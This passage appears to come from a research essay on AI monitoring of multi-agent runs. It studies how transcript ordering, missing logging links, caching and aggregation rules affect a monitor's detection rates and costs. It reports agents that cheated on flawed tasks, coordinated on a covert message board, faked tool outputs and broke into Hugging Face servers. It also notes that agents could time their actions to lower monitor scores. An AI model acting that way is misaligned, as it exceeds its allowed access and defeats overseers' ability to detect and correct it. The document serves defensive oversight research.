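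*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used much longer records. It tested whether nine language models could find intrusions in computer logs, some with over 100,000 events. A model first picks out suspicious events. Software then adds the programs, files and network connections linked to them, shuffles the parts of the resulting graph to reduce position bias, and writes the graph as text. A model reconstructs the attack from this text. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote over several answers improved detection, so they made voting the default.

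Of these experiments, this one is closest to the remedy, because its text comes from a graph of dependencies and has no natural order. But the text is shuffled during preparation, before the vote, so the monitor appears to reread the same shuffled text for each vote. The shuffle can also put an effect before its cause, which never happens in a valid interleaving.

Some models still missed most of the malicious items. On one dataset, everything GPT-4.1 reported was malicious, but its Matthews correlation (1 for perfect detection, 0 for chance) was only 0.25. When malicious items are very rare, this measure is approximately the square root of precision times recall, so GPT-4.1 found only about 6% of them.

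### Comparing five orders with five rereadings

Pramod and colleagues describe how to extend their framework to several agents by having the monitor read all the agents' messages sorted by time. This order is one of many possible interleavings, and their benchmark contains no multi-agent runs. The missing experiment would compare reading a run in K different orders with reading it K times in one order, using recorded multi-agent runs whose dependencies are known.

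With K = 5, a program could draw five valid orders of each run at random and have the monitor read each one five times, giving 25 scores. Taking one score from each order simulates the remedy, and taking all five scores from one order simulates the baseline. The 25 scores also show how much of the variation comes from order and how much from rerun noise. Five more readings of the logged order would test the baseline that operators are most likely to use.

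When the two methods have equal false alarm rates, the number of harmful runs needed to compare them depends on how often their verdicts differ. If the verdicts differ on 20% of harmful runs and the better method detects 10 percentage points more of them, an experiment would need about 155 harmful runs to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

To give rereading a fair chance, the baseline should use a temperature at which the monitor's answers vary and remain accurate.

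Five answers from a monitor can cost less if they all come from the same order. As Pramod and colleagues point out, a server that draws several samples from one text has to read the text only once, so extra samples add only output. Suppose a transcript has 30,000 tokens, each answer has 200, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Reading five different orders and answering once for each then costs as much as 5 × (30,000 + 1,000) = 155,000 input tokens. For the same price, a monitor could read one order once and give 125 answers. Some providers, however, return only one answer per request and charge the full price for the text each time. With those providers, reading five orders costs the same as reading one order five times.

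## Records of real concurrent runs, and what several readings cost

Records of real runs usually show what each agent did and in what order, but they often lack links between agents. Without these links, a program can generate orders that could not have happened, which distort the combined score. Even with a complete record, each extra order adds the cost of reading the transcript again, though an operator can avoid part of that cost.

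### About 1,200 agents and a message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark and meant them to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for ways to cheat noticed that they shared a cache of software packages, and one of them started a message board there. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack.

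The three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading. In each of twelve sweeps, the model went through every transcript in pieces, looked for one kind of behaviour, and rated the relevant steps from 1 to 5. Other agents searched the transcripts for context and wrote up the results.

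The sweeps read one agent's transcript at a time, so they needed no order across agents. To connect the agents, the model picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, and a program matched the written messages to the read ones. Each match is the kind of link a partial order needs. In a test on 100 random messages, the search found the exact step that wrote the message for 93, and probably the right agent for six more.

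This method avoids the order effect between agents, but each call shows the monitor other agents' work only through the messages that reached the agent it is reading about. Reading the whole run in several interleavings was not feasible at this scale, because holding back one agent at a time would take up to 1,200 orders, each containing all the transcripts. But an operator could use the traced messages to find a few agents that worked together and reorder only their steps.

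Here too, the results depended on the question asked. An early search for deception missed that agents were faking the results of their own tool calls. A later sweep for tampering found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, but still missed the agent that had started the board.

### 131 sessions in the order of the log

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a smaller run in more detail. Their open-source tool puts the events of a run on one timeline and has language models label them. In this run, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to write a machine learning paper. It launched subagents 79 times, and the run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them by subagents. The run included 131 separately logged sessions, counting scheduled tasks and chats.

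A program searched the log for sessions that read a file after another session had written it. It found 922 cases, 346 of them between two subagents. Two thirds involved the manuscript folder. In one case, a subagent opened a review of the draft after receiving instructions to fix five major and four minor problems.

The timeline follows the order of the source log. Pilditch and colleagues warn that positions on it do not show how much time passed, the exact order of events across agents, or whether two agents worked at the same time. A monitor reading it from top to bottom would therefore see the events in one order, which may not be the order in which they happened. The program also uses the log's order to decide which writes came before a read, so an error in that order could create a false link.

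The analysis gives a measure of rerun noise, which is how much a model's labels vary when it reads the same text again. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times under each of two schemes. All five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs under one scheme and 82.1% under the other. When the same model judged why a session had opened a shared file, its five answers agreed in 166 of 214 cases (77.6%). So if five different orders gave unanimous labels for 80% of outputs, that would not be evidence of an order effect. The output labels describe activities such as debugging or writing, however, and suspicion scores may be more or less stable.

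### What the logs leave out

The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. To test the estimates, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the known times around them. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any.

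Agents posted a message or file on the board about every six seconds on average, so an error of 12 seconds can put an action on the wrong side of a couple of posts.

Even the sequence of a single agent's steps had gaps. When an agent's working environment reset, its latest steps disappeared from the transcript and from its memory, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent later saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts ended early, and one agent's background program posted a message about three and a half hours after the last recorded step. A partial order built from such records contains messages with no recorded step that produced them.

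Reordering cannot correct the faked tool calls, because those steps never happened as recorded. In one transcript, a command that should print REAL is followed by the output SPOOFTEST, because another command had run in its place.

The log Pilditch and colleagues used records when the main agent launched a subagent, which links parent to child. Their analysis omits some command-line actions and direct messages between agents. They recommend that agent software record what each read returned, which version of a file an agent saw, and what each subagent sent back. If two agents have written to the same file and the log has no version numbers, it may be impossible for a program to determine whose text a third agent read.

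Logging a long operation as a single event can also mislead a monitor. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* describes a flight-booking agent that reads a travel date of 14 June from shared memory and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent then books the flight for the 14th. If the log records only the booking, the agent appears to have ignored the new date. The monitor can tell that the agent read the date before the user changed it if the log also records when that read happened.

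In tests with GPT-4o, outdated reads of this kind occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads. The author designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce extreme results, so the figures do not show how common the problem is in practice. The author calls finding such failures in production records an open question.

### Recording the links or inferring them

SymTrace, the recorder built by Luan and colleagues, keeps both the dependency graph and the order in which events were observed. It captures every model request and tool call that the agent software exposes, with its result, and records each pass through a loop as a separate event.

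Luan and colleagues used the records to replay 536 failed runs. Replaying reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% when they just reran the task. The replay follows the observed order as well as the graph, so this result does not show that the other orders the graph permits were really possible. SymTrace would presumably miss a background program that posts messages without making a recorded tool call.

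If nobody recorded which actions depend on which, *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* shows how to infer these dependencies from many successful runs of the same task. Its example is setting up cloud servers. After creating a private network, an agent can create a switch and a security group in either order, but it must create the group before setting the group's access rules. If some runs create the switch first and others create the group first, the method can infer that neither depends on the other.

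The inference requires that the order of steps vary between runs. If two independent steps each come first half the time, five runs will show both orders with probability 94%. If agents put the same step first 90% of the time, that probability falls to 41%. In the other 59% of cases, all five runs show the same order, which looks like evidence of a dependency.

The method keeps a dependency if its estimated probability is at least one third, because a missing dependency can crash the task while an unnecessary one only slows it down. The same caution makes sense for monitoring. But the method relies on dependencies that recur from run to run, and misbehaviour may create a link only once. If agent A passes a secret to agent B through a file that no other run uses for this purpose, earlier successful runs will not show that link.

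### What one missing link does

If the invented run's log lacks the link from a2 to b2, a program draws from all 20 shuffles, and in half of them B sends the secret before A writes it.

The effect on the score depends on what the monitor returns for these impossible orders. If it doesn't link the two steps, it may return 0.3, as it does for valid orders in which they are apart. Or it may return a higher score, say 0.8, because B sends a secret of unknown origin. The table compares both cases with a complete record, at a threshold of 0.6.

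| Record | Maximum of 5 flags | Majority vote of 5 flags | Mean over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link recorded | 92% | 32% | 0.54 |
| Link missing, impossible orders score 0.3 | 67% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Link missing, impossible orders score 0.8 | 99.8% | 84% | 0.67 |

In the second row, the impossible orders reduce the share of orders that raise a flag from 40% to 20%, which hurts the vote most. The maximum still needs only one revealing order, but five draws are less likely to include one.

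In the third row, every rule is more likely to flag the run, but often for the wrong reason. In most of the flagged orders, B appears to get the secret from somewhere other than A's file, so a reviewer may look in the wrong place.

The same reaction also causes false alarms. Suppose A writes a harmless list of test files, B reads it and runs the tests, and every valid order scores 0.3. If the log is missing the link between A's write and B's read, and the monitor gives 0.8 whenever B uses a list that does not exist yet, half of the 20 orders raise a flag. Taking the maximum score of five orders flags the run 97% of the time, and taking a majority vote flags it 50% of the time. The mean over all orders is 0.55, just below the threshold. Collecting harmless runs to set the threshold would reveal the problem only if their logs had the same gaps.

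The damage from a missing link depends on where the two steps are. If B's last step, b3, read what A wrote in a1, only one of the 20 shuffles would put the read before the write. If b1 read what A wrote in a3, 19 of the 20 would. Links between an early write and a late read are therefore fairly safe to lose, but links from one agent's last step to another's first are essential.

False links are usually less harmful than missing ones. If the record wrongly requires a1 to come before b1, 7 of the 10 valid orders remain, and the monitor flags 2 of them. This lowers the share of flagged orders from 40% to 29%. Leaving out the true link lowers it to 20% when the impossible orders score 0.3. A false link also adds no impossible orders. An operator who is unsure about a link should therefore normally keep it, unless that would fix nearly every event in the order of the log.

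A program can find some missing links by comparing texts. If an unusual string appears in something A wrote and later in something B read, A's write probably came first. METR similarly used unique identifiers in the messages to match writes with reads. Comparing texts would not find a secret that B encoded or paraphrased.

### When the observed order is evidence

One objection to reordering is that the original order of concurrent events can be informative. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tested a way of faking tool results by injecting too much output into their own tool calls. After all the volunteers had fallen silent, another agent warned them to stop. METR found that seven agents' runs had ended in the five minutes before this warning, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment had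 crashed the agents, but the timing supports that explanation.

No message connects the seven endings, so they would count as concurrent in the partial order. A random interleaving could scatter them across the text, where they would look to a monitor like seven unrelated agents stopping at different points.

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* also supports the objection, because it treats the order of independent steps as partly the agent's choice. It assumes that agents tend to start with steps that much of the later work depends on, and calls this a useful approximation, not a description of how agents decide. Even so, if an agent normally runs the tests before it asks for approval, a run where it asks first may deserve attention, even though neither step depends on the other.

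The observed order may also reflect links that the log doesn't record. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes passed files through outside services. If one agent uploads a file to such a service and another changes its plan half a minute later, their order in the log may be the only sign that the second reacted to the first.

These arguments are strongest when an investigator wants to know what happened at about the same time or who might have influenced whom, and weaker when a monitor judges one agent's conduct. In Bollig's code-review example, for instance, the committer had not yet been notified of the failed test.

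An operator can keep both kinds of evidence by adding the observed order, with its timestamps, as one more reading. If the operator takes the maximum score, the extra reading cannot lower it, so an agent cannot reduce its score by choosing when to act. But the extra reading can cause more false alarms, and the verdict again depends on how the log lists concurrent events. With a mean or a vote, the observed order could also lower the result, so an agent's timing could work in its favour.

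Ordinary software can check some timing patterns without a language model, for example by counting how many runs end in each five-minute interval. The monitor could then read the reordered transcripts without timestamps, and the operator would use the timing check as separate evidence.

### The price of K readings

Without any savings, K readings cost K times as much as one. Suppose a transcript has 200,000 tokens and a provider charges $5 per million input tokens. One reading then costs $1, three cost $3 and five cost $5, plus a small amount for the monitor's answers. An operator with 10,000 such runs a day would pay $10,000 a day for one reading of each run, $30,000 for three or $50,000 for five.

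Long runs cost far more to read. At the same price, reading the 13 million tokens generated in the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed would cost $65 for one reading and $325 for five, excluding the output of the agents' tools. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, including the repeated sweeps and all the follow-up analysis.

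Caching can reduce the computation needed for repeated readings. After a server processes a text, it can keep the results and reuse them for another request that starts with exactly the same text. It can reuse them only up to the first difference, because a language model's processing of each word depends on everything before it. If one event is moved, the server must therefore recompute everything from the first change onward, even if the last hundred pages are unchanged.

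The figures in the next table are for a provider that charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens and nothing for storing them. In the middle column, the first 60% of the transcript is the same in every order, for instance because the main agent works alone before it launches its subagents.

| Readings | Different orders, no shared beginning | Different orders, first 60% shared | Same order reread |
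|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $3.00 | $1.92 | $1.20 |
| 5 | $5.00 | $2.84 | $1.40 |

With these prices, five different orders cost two to three and a half times as much as five readings of one order. The ratio depends mainly on when the agents start working concurrently. If two independent agents start at once, two random interleavings share only about one event on average before they differ.

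An operator could choose orders that differ only near the end, but then the early events would be in the same order every time. Putting the monitor's instructions before the transcript at least lets all the readings share them.

The software of Pilditch and colleagues can cache a judge's complete response and return it if the same request comes again. It keeps a separate cache for each of the repeated judgements. With a shared cache, a program could return the first answer five times, making the monitor appear perfectly consistent.

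### Reordering only part of the transcript

Often only part of a run is concurrent. If that part is 40,000 of the 200,000 tokens, the monitor can read the whole transcript once and then reread only the concurrent part in four more orders. Without caching, this costs $1.00 + 4 × $0.20 = $1.80.

Scoring only an excerpt makes the monitor less accurate, but nobody appears to have measured by how much for interleaved runs. The excerpt leaves out the user's instructions and earlier warnings, which may determine whether a step is harmful. Adding a short summary of the rest would help, but it can omit the decisive detail. Scores from an excerpt also aren't comparable with scores from a full transcript, so the operator needs a separate threshold for each.

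If the concurrent part comes at the end, the monitor can read the full transcript each time instead of excerpts, and with caching only the last 40,000 tokens are billed at full price. Five readings then cost $2.12, only slightly more than with excerpts. Caching saves nothing if the concurrent part comes at the beginning.

### Stopping early

A program can also stop reading once the remaining readings cannot change the verdict. How much this saves depends on the aggregation rule.

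If the program takes the maximum of the verdicts, it can stop at the first flag. The invented run, which the monitor flags in 40% of the orders, then takes 2.3 readings on average instead of five. But most runs are harmless and rarely flagged, so stopping early saves almost nothing on them. If the monitor flags a harmless run in 1% of the orders, the program still needs 4.9 readings on average.

With a majority vote of five, the program can stop as soon as three readings agree. The same harmless run then takes just over three readings on average, nearly 40% fewer than the full five. If the operator lowers the threshold until each reading flags 10.6% of harmless runs, the vote's false alarm rate is 1% and the average is still only 3.3 readings.

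The mean falls in between or does as well as the vote, depending on the scores. If each of the first three readings gives 0.1 and the threshold is 0.6, two further scores of 1 would bring the mean to only 0.46, so the program can stop.

None of these rules changes the verdict that all five readings would have given, so the false alarm rate stays the same. But they take longer than running all five readings at once, because the program has to wait for each answer before deciding whether to continue. Five simultaneous readings take about as long as one. The delay matters for a gate, because the agent has to wait for the verdict.

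### Rereading only the doubtful runs

Most savings come from reading every run once and rereading only those with a middling score. If 5% of runs get such a score and the monitor reads each in four more orders, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2 readings per run. At the prices above, that costs $1.20, compared with $5 for reading every run in all five orders.

This scheme is weak because a run is read again only if its first score falls in the middle band. If the band extends from 0.4 to 0.8, the invented run is never read again, since it scores either 0.9, which raises a flag immediately, or 0.3, which is below the band. Detection therefore stays at 40%, while taking the maximum of five readings would raise it to 92%. Regardless of how many extra readings the operator allows, detection cannot exceed the probability that the first score reaches the bottom of the band.

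Lowering the bottom of the band to 0.25 would restore the 92%, because every order of the invented run would then lead to either a flag or four more readings. But harmless runs that score above 0.25 would also get four more readings. If these make up 40% of all runs, the average rises to 2.6 readings per run, about half as many as reading every run five times.

A middle band works well if order mainly shifts scores near the threshold, as the experiments on judges suggest, but badly if order moves a verdict from one extreme to the other, as it did for the most stable judges in the gate experiment.

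Pilditch and colleagues check labels in stages, with a safeguard against this problem. A second round reviews labels for which the judge's confidence or the agreement between judgements is below 0.6, plus a random sample, 5% by default. An operator could likewise reread a random 5% of the runs outside the middle band, which would raise the average from 1.2 to 1.39 readings per run.

In the invented run, the random sample would raise the detection rate only from 40% to about 43%. Its main use is to show how often a run that scored low in the first order gets a flag in another. If this happens often, the operator can widen the band or improve the monitor.

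The partial order can also be used to choose which runs to reread, without relying on the first score. A run without concurrent events has only one order. A run in which agents worked at the same time and exchanged information through shared files has many orders, and its related steps may end up far apart. If a fifth of all runs are of this kind and the monitor reads those five times and the rest once, the average is 1.8 readings per run. The invented run would be among those reread, and taking the maximum of its five scores would detect it 92% of the time. This selection fails if the log omits the shared file, because the program then cannot detect that the two agents exchanged anything.
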